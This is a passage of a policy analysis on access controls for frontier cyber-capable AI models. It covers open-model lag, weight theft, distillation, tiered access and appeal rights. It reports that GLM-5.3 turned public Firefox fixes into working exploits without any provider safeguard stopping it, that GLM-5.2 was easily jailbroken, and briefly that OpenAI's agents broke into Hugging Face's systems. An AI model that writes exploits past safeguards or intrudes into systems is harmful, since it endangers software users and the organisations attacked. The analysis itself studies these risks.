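| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Overall | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Overall | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Cyber | about 4 months |
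| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 (GLM-5.3) | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune models to questions they have seen. Private results are therefore a better guide to how models will handle unfamiliar work. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and the gap had narrowed by the following summer.

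AISI published a newer comparison on 8 December 2026, after testing Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that these networks, unlike AISI's older simulations, had baseline defences such as real-time antivirus. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither completed the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the result puts them in the same class. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

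Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had looked much weaker in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code, whereas the strongest models did so for about 20. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as Kimi K3 with substantially more training after the initial run. The two sets of tests differ, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but they show that a reassuring result for an open model can become outdated within months.

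### Restriction as buying time

If competitors will publish a similar model anyway, restricting access can only delay misuse. AISI calls this delay a "preparation time" for defenders who already have the closed model. The delay has recently been just under five months for Anthropic's restricted models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days later. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and Moonshot promised Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, 148 days later.

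GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

Defenders benefit from the delay if they can repair a flaw before attackers get a model that can exploit it:

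spare time = lag − (time to find the flaw + time to repair it + time for users to install the repair)

Firefox is a favourable case. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. If Mozilla takes 30 days to find and fix a flaw, waits up to 7 days for its next weekly update, and allows another 60 days for slow users to install it, the whole process takes up to 97 days. That leaves 51 days to spare if the lag is 148 days. The 60 days are a guess, but Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some users update slowly.

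Many open-source projects would not patch their flaws within the lag. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and by 2 November it knew of 629 patches. Even if all of those patches fixed flaws from that group, only 39% of the group had been patched after 164 days, which is longer than the lag. Physical systems probably take even longer, since a security specialist points out in SecureWorld's *Alert* that owners seldom patch networked cameras, door controls and heating systems.

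The calculation assumes that defenders get the closed model on its first day. The organisations Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing came close to that, but most security teams could not apply for a Mythos-class model until 6 October, more than five weeks after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. They had some alternatives, including OpenAI's verified tiers and Anthropic's scanning product, but they got no head start from Mythos Preview itself, because attackers could download a model almost as good before these teams could apply. The calculation also assumes that attackers have no other route, such as a stolen account or a model of their own, and that the next open model will take as long to arrive as the last one.

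It also assumes that a published fix helps only defenders. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested that assumption with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing. No provider's safeguards stopped the attacks. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, and the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

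If a fix becomes public seven days before users receive it and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit, users are exposed for five days even if they install every update immediately. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time before release. Restricting access to models doesn't help much here, because the attacker uses an open model and the published fix.

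Gaining time is a poor reason to restrict a model indefinitely, because the advantage shrinks once comparable weights are public. These figures apply only to cybersecurity, and nobody has measured a comparable lag for dangerous biological abilities.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open model to match it. They can use the stolen model without filters or monitoring, and the developer may never find out. Theft is less harmful than publication if the thief doesn't share the weights, but the thief could also publish them.

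RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a company's defences should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 adds routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 adds their highest-priority operations.

Anthropic's security recommendations depend on what a model can do. If a model could help people with basic training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside software and updates. For models that could help develop new weapons or automate AI research, it recommends roughly level 4 security. For automated research, it also wants developers to guard against their own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic's policy does not require developers bound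 by a credible safety regime to treat one another as potential thieves, so the security a company needs depends partly on who else is under the same rules.

Model weights form a very large file, so developers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves their networks. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 3 terabytes. A thief who could move 10 megabytes a second out of the company's network would need about three and a half days to copy it. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take almost a year, which would give security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data as part of its 2025 safeguards. These limits would not stop someone who walked out with a storage drive or found a connection the company had overlooked, so developers also need to control who can access the weights.

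### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It requires no access to the weights and produces an imitation instead of an exact copy. A developer that sells its model's answers to the public can't entirely prevent distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number that a busy programmer could easily reach. A developer that judges each account separately would probably miss the pattern, so it has to look across accounts for shared payment details, similar prompts or coordinated timing.

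Developers can also verify more users, warn one another about suspicious accounts, and hide a model's full reasoning, which would teach an imitator more than the final answer does. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model. All these measures burden some honest users. Verified access gives extra protection against distillation, because a company that can't become a Mythos customer can't easily collect Mythos's answers. But an imitator could learn general programming from Fable, then add hacking skills through its own training.

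Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the progress in Chinese open models comes from distillation. Some researchers suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but they did not prove it. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at building models, which it has done since 2021. The answer affects how much time a restriction can gain. If open developers depend heavily on distillation, blocking it would lengthen their lag. If they mostly rely on their own research, blocking it would make little difference, and controls on the chips they need for training would matter more.

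### The case for open release

People who run a model on their own hardware do not have to share private data with its developer, and the model stays the same until they change it. AISI, which warns about the risks of open models, counts both as benefits and uses open weights in some of its own safety research. Vonk values a model that nobody can take away or reprice. The US government's order of June 2026 lends some support to that argument, because customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 overnight, which could not have happened with a downloaded model.

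Open models also reach defenders whom trusted-access programmes exclude. Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos. The company argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

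Lower prices matter most to people in poorer countries. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable. Open models also let local developers adapt a system to a language that large companies neglect. But running an open model can still cost money. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, far too large for an ordinary computer, so many users will have to rent it from a hosting company and give up some privacy. Models small enough for consumer hardware lag behind, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year.

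Competition from open models also benefits customers of closed ones. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A customer who can switch to an open model has more power to object to high prices, broad filters or intrusive data rules.

### The case for limits at the frontier

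Most people who favour limits accept these benefits for weaker models. They object to publishing dangerous models because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Criminals also gain from low prices, privacy and freedom from monitoring. A security consultant told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The slow repair of open-source software supports Papadatos's argument. Hugging Face's example shows that defenders can use open models well, but the company has far more technical staff than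 most hospitals.

Restricting access to one developer's model achieves less if an equally capable model is already public. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, keeping Mythos 5 from an honest security team did little to protect anyone from attacks that strong. There is a better case for withholding a model that is well ahead of every open one, as GPT-6 Astra was when it launched. Limits on frontier models therefore have to change as open models improve.

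Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. Two weeks may be long enough to scan important software, but it is much too short for most maintainers to fix the flaws that a scan finds.

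### Three tiers run by public bodies

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) would take decisions about open release away from individual developers. National AI safety institutes or similar bodies would place each system in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
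| 2: Exploration | Research, development and business | Users who meet checks that become stricter with capability | Open or restricted |
| 3: Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with records of use | Not public |

The body would rate a system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors or misuse in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier. A model for schools that needed little autonomy but could write advanced exploits would rate 3 on capability and 1 on everything else. It would be in Tier 3, and the company could not publish its weights. A small model for designing viruses could also be in Tier 3 because of its field, even if its training used far less computation than the thresholds in European and American law.

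Public bodies would be easier to hold to account than a company that judges its own model, and the rule is clear that the highest risk rating determines a model's tier. But this means one mistaken score can keep a useful model closed. The proposal also relies on tests that are still unreliable for the hardest task, deciding where Tier 2 ends and Tier 3 begins.

The tiers would be difficult to apply to developers in other countries. If Britain's AISI placed Kimi K3.1 Pro in Tier 3, Moonshot could ignore the decision, and anyone in Britain could still find a copy online. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Companies follow IETF standards mainly because their products otherwise wouldn't connect with everyone else's. An open model works whether or not its developer cooperates with a standards body, so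 Moonshot would not have the same incentive.

Governments can put indirect pressure on foreign developers. The US framework for reviewing models leaves out open ones, but Axios reports that American officials have considered other measures against Chinese models. One would let US companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would use the Commerce Department's Entity List to cut off unlicensed access. Such rules could make an open model less profitable and keep it out of large businesses. They would barely affect a criminal who already had a copy, and would mostly deprive law-abiding defenders of a tool.

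China's government could bind Chinese developers directly, so the tiers could cover most of the frontier if China and the United States agreed on similar limits and each enforced them at home. If one country applied Tier 3 without such an agreement, it would stop its own companies from publishing their best models while people continued to download foreign ones. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish regardless, and claim only that their system would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

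An agreed delay might be easier to negotiate than a permanent ban. Developers could host a new model and earn money from it for a fixed period before publishing the weights. During that period, selected defenders in several countries could use the model to repair important software. Z.ai has already done this with a two-week delay. A delay of several months would be a bigger sacrifice for an open developer, and it would help only if the developers closest behind it accepted the delay too.

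## Who decides, and who is left out

On 10 September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Claude Mythos 5 and was testing it. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), selected partners had received the model in June. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good as Mythos 5 at simulated attacks, by 4 November. ENISA therefore had 55 days with Mythos 5 before anyone could download a comparable model, while a partner given access on 9 June had up to 148.

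### Europe's wait for Mythos

When Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview in April, it included few European authorities. Some regulators and executives complained that they had not been told about the flaws the model revealed, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Later that month Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called on the EU to demand access. The Next Web reported that the bank argued European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model.

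When euro-area finance ministers discussed Anthropic's Mythos model in early May, no EU government could use it. A senior official said governments were hearing only rumours about what it could do. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* also reports that the White House was blocking Anthropic from admitting more users while the NSA was using the model. According to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026), Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said Anthropic had briefed the Commission, but he wanted European companies to be able to test their own defences.

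OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model and began contacting member states. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led these talks for the company, said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions and utilities were properly defended. The week before, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes both events). Competition between developers gave the EU an alternative supplier.

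By 1 June Anthropic had decided to give ENISA access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Then the US export order of 12 June barred foreign users from Mythos 5. The American security companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the older preview while ENISA was cut off, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Two weeks later the US government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

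Accounts differ on whether ENISA had lost access or never had it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes the months before September as a negotiation, so early reports that ENISA had already received the model may have been premature. It is also unclear how much of the delay Washington caused and how much was due to security arrangements in Europe. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI.

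Another ally, Japan, had a shorter wait. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported in early June that the Japanese government had been given access. There may be a good reason for treating the two allies differently, but nobody has published one.

One argument for giving companies such as Microsoft access before ENISA is that the agency writes little of the software Europe runs on, so giving it early access would probably have led to fewer repairs. But ENISA could have told 27 governments how seriously to take the claims about Mythos, at a time when they had to rely on Anthropic and Washington.

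### What exclusion does to allies

RUSI names three dangers in how developers and the US government now control access. Rules fragment because each developer and government makes its own. Countries other than the United States are excluded. A government can capture developers because each negotiates with it alone.

RUSI predicts that exclusion will lead countries to build their own models or rely more on open ones, including Chinese ones. It cites a new EU package on technological sovereignty, a British industry coalition that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on the Chinese model Qwen. During the June suspension, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*).

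Some of this would have happened anyway. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that RUSI also mentions, in February, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Launching a model during a competitor's outage is also better evidence of marketing than of quality. Still, the suspension gave governments a concrete reason to pay for an alternative, and a country that has built one has less need to accept American conditions later.

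### Small organisations and poorer countries

FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026), written for people who work on financial services in developing countries, predicts that models like Mythos will put those countries further behind in dealing with cyber risks. Project Glasswing's members were mostly large American technology companies and major financial institutions, and the guide says it is unclear whether the protection they develop will reach microfinance lenders, mobile-money operators and community banks. The International Monetary Fund warned that developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses" (quoted in Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*).

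Kenya, which relies heavily on mobile money, shows how exposed such a country can be. Reported cases of cyber fraud in its banking sector rose from 153 to 353 in 2024, and losses nearly quadrupled to 1.5 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats*. These figures predate Mythos, so they measure the existing problem rather than the harm of being left out.

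A mobile-money operator in Nairobi may not need access to Mythos. Much of its software comes from large foreign companies, and if they find and fix the flaws first, the operator is safer once it installs the updates. Their head start doesn't help with software the operator wrote itself or has configured badly. For that software, it needs someone to run the scan and make the repairs. Managed services and output-only products could help it more than a place in a programme it lacks the staff to use.

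### Criteria, reasons and appeals

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what people can do if they are denied access. The table applies these questions, and one about the decision-maker's own interests, to two companies and two governments.

| Decider | Are the criteria public? | Does a refused party get reasons? | Can it appeal? | What does the decider gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
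| Anthropic, cyber tiers | Mostly, with some broad factors | A general list of possible reasons | Its guidance offers a new application after seven days | Sells access; competes with some applicants |
| OpenAI, individual cyber access | Account rules are; the checks behind an identity decision are not | Support staff cannot give details | Support staff cannot overturn a decision; some people can try again | Sells access |
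| US government, Executive Order 14409 | No: the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | No duty in the order | No route in the order | Early access to models and influence over developers |
| European Commission, AI Act | Yes, in the Act | Yes, for formal decisions | Yes, in the EU's courts | No sales, but possible political interests |

The Commission does best on paper, but it has yet to restrict a model, and its powers concern developers, not individual users.

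Anthropic's written criteria are detailed, and it aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait, if they qualify. In October Anthropic listed reasons why it might refuse an organisation. Applicants can fix some of these, such as weak security controls or poor evidence of identity, but not others, such as the legal environment they operate in or the risk that someone could compel them to share their access. Anthropic is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest security company in a country with an intrusive government could reapply every seven days and be refused each time.

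The top tier raises a different problem for applicants outside the United States, because Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. A European company that tests power grids would have to pass this review to use the model on European infrastructure, and would have to explain what work it could not do at the tier below.

OpenAI relies more on automated checks for individuals. In one forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had approved them instantly, while OpenAI kept rejecting them even though its identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. Alenezi, a bug bounty hunter (someone who earns rewards for reporting flaws), described a similar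 problem in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*. Another user wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their access disappeared a day after approval.

Forum complaints come from people the system failed, so they can't show how often it fails. But OpenAI has confirmed at least one fault. On the help page for the programme, now called Daybreak, the company says a technical error led it to remove access from some individual accounts. It apologised and told those people to apply again, without promising to restore their access. OpenAI now allows some applicants another attempt, which improves on the earlier answer. It also says that the programme isn't available in every region, and that it cannot approve people for whom the programme is unavailable, whatever their qualifications.

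Independent researchers can get access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's filters in the morning and whose application was approved within three hours. The newsletter concluded from early cases that approval depended on public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or credited flaws. That favours people with an established reputation over those who have less to show because they are starting out or work on confidential contracts. People on individual plans may also have fewer ways to apply. According to a support reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, enterprise teams could join through Cursor but people on individual plans could not.

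### What the deciders gain

Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor that gets access can find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match, so the developer's decision can affect which vendor wins customers.

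Anthropic also competes with some of these vendors. It has offered Mythos 5 to business customers through its own scanner, Claude Security, since August. In October, Anthropic said in its guidance that it was not yet reviewing applications from verified companies that wanted to sell products built on the models. It has since opened applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model. Anthropic may have had a good safety reason for starting with a product it controlled. There is no public evidence that it delayed anyone to protect its sales, but a vendor that suspects it did has no independent party to ask.

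Governments gain from access decisions too. RUSI points out that being an early partner of the US government can help a developer win contracts, so developers have a reason to agree to requests they could refuse. Anthropic had little leverage in June because the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis from India, Reddy adds that the government helps choose the trusted partners who get early access, so taking part becomes a competitive advantage.

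RUSI argues that a shared, published standard would make this pressure easier to resist, since a developer could point to a rule that applies to everyone. The pressure would remain, though, because a government that can shut down a model by letter can also ignore an industry standard.

### How well the replies answer the critics

Developers can reply that critics compare restricted access with the wrong alternative. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, vetting lets the company offer riskier capabilities to more defenders, although it won't prevent all misuse. If the alternative to vetting is no release at all, every defender admitted is a gain. This is a strong argument for having a programme, but it doesn't justify refusing applicants without explanation.

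Some of the other replies have figures behind them:

| Reply | Published figures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes are growing | Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200; OpenAI announced access for thousands of people | How many applied, how many were refused, and where they were |
| Identity checks are objective | Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier | Error rates, and whether some countries or kinds of applicant fail more often |
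| Open-source projects get credits | Anthropic's $35 million fund | How many repairs the credits paid for |
| Output-only products reach people without a security team | None on how many small organisations use them | Whether those organisations can act on the results |
| A slow start prevented harm | Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April | How many attacks those fixes prevented |

The last reply matters most but is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Mozilla's fixes are the best evidence that early access did some good, since attackers can no longer use those flaws on updated browsers. But the fixes don't show that other defenders had to be excluded to get that benefit, since Anthropic could have admitted Mozilla and ENISA in the same week.

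Publishing approval rates by tier, country and type of applicant would help test several of these claims at little risk. If Anthropic disclosed that it had approved, say, 80% of applicants from Germany and 30% from Kenya, critics would know which disparities to investigate, while an attacker would learn almost nothing. Kembery and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies publish their criteria for widening, reducing and refusing access. They also wanted governments to consider how to help people who lose access, which no government did for Anthropic's customers in June.

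### Precedents in biology and banking

The United States already vets people who want access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it can hold any on a published list, such as the Ebola virus. The FBI checks each person who would have access. Those barred by law include people facing serious criminal charges, foreigners who are in the country unlawfully, and nationals, other than permanent residents, of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. The June export order, by comparison, covered Canadians. The programme's approval lasts for up to three years, and a person who is refused can appeal in writing. The health and agriculture departments run the programme and do not make money from the laboratories they approve.

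The programme shows that the rules for access to something very dangerous can be public and open to appeal, but it would be hard to copy directly. It covers a few hundred laboratories, which inspectors can visit, while hundreds of thousands of applicants may eventually need advanced cyber capabilities. The law requires officials to review the list of pathogens every two years, and a developer might release a dozen models in that time. Access to a model is also harder to contain than a pathogen, because a stolen login works from anywhere, while a pathogen has to be physically moved.

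Banks are closer in scale. They have to identify their customers, watch for suspicious payments and report them, under rules that governments write and private companies apply. As in AI, a company can expect to lose money by accepting a customer even when society would benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving a small security company AI access would prevent $20,000 of damage to its clients, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone misuses the account and causes $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5,000, so society gains $15,000 by admitting the company. But if the developer would earn $1,000 from the account and lose $200 million if the misuse happened, its expected loss of $2,000 exceeds its earnings, so it refuses. Many banks have made a similar choice, closing the accounts of money-transfer businesses serving poorer countries because the profit did not justify the risk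 of a penalty. This practice is known as de-risking.

A 2014 EU directive gives consumers who legally reside in the EU the right to a basic bank account. A bank that refuses an applicant must give the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain, but it can withhold the reason if disclosing it would harm national security or efforts against money laundering. AI developers could adopt the same rule for refusals in their lowest cyber tier. Most rejected applicants would then learn why they were refused, and developers could withhold the reason in the few cases where it would help a criminal.

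The comparison with banking fails in two ways. Someone rejected by one bank can try dozens of others, but very few developers have a model as strong as Mythos or Astra. And a basic bank account can do limited damage, so a legal right to one carries little risk, whereas a right to the AI tier that allows users to generate exploits would be much harder to defend.

### Company, agency or independent body

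| | Company | Government agency | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best and sees how people use it | Has intelligence about attackers, but depends on the company for details of the model | Has to recruit or borrow both kinds |
| Speed | Days or weeks for most applicants | Varies: GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days, with more review before it | Untested for models |
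| Conflict of interest | Earns money from access and may compete with applicants | May favour its own country's companies or political allies | Depends on who funds and appoints it |
| Recourse | Whatever the company offers | Courts, if there is a formal decision to challenge | Whatever its rules provide |

Independent bodies already make some decisions about who gets access. IBBIS, the biosecurity organisation, assesses requests for the sensitive data from the study of AI-designed proteins and DNA screening. But that is one dataset with specialised users, and vetting thousands of security teams would be a different job. Toh and Jain's proposal would have national institutes place models in tiers, but somebody would still have to judge each applicant.

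It makes sense to divide the work, since no single body is best at all of it. A public body could set the criteria, developers could apply them, and an independent panel could hear appeals. Developers would still do the part that needs speed and knowledge of the model, but they would no longer have the final say over people they have a commercial reason to refuse or admit.

Appeals need not be expensive. If 200,000 organisations and people applied in a year, developers refused 5% and a fifth of those appealed, the panel would get 2,000 cases. At four hours each, they would take 8,000 hours, the work of about five full-time reviewers. These numbers are also invented, and some cases would take far longer, but even ten times the cost would be small for companies of this size.

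Public criteria would take longer. RUSI accepts that standards bodies move slowly, and suggests agreeing first on a common vocabulary, minimum disclosure rules, and published criteria for what triggers a government review and who qualifies as a trusted partner. Formal standards could follow.

A panel that reviews companies' decisions could have helped the researcher whom OpenAI's identity check kept rejecting, but not ENISA in June, when the US Commerce Department made the decision. Only the president, Congress or an American court could have overruled the department, and a foreign agency has little influence over any of them.
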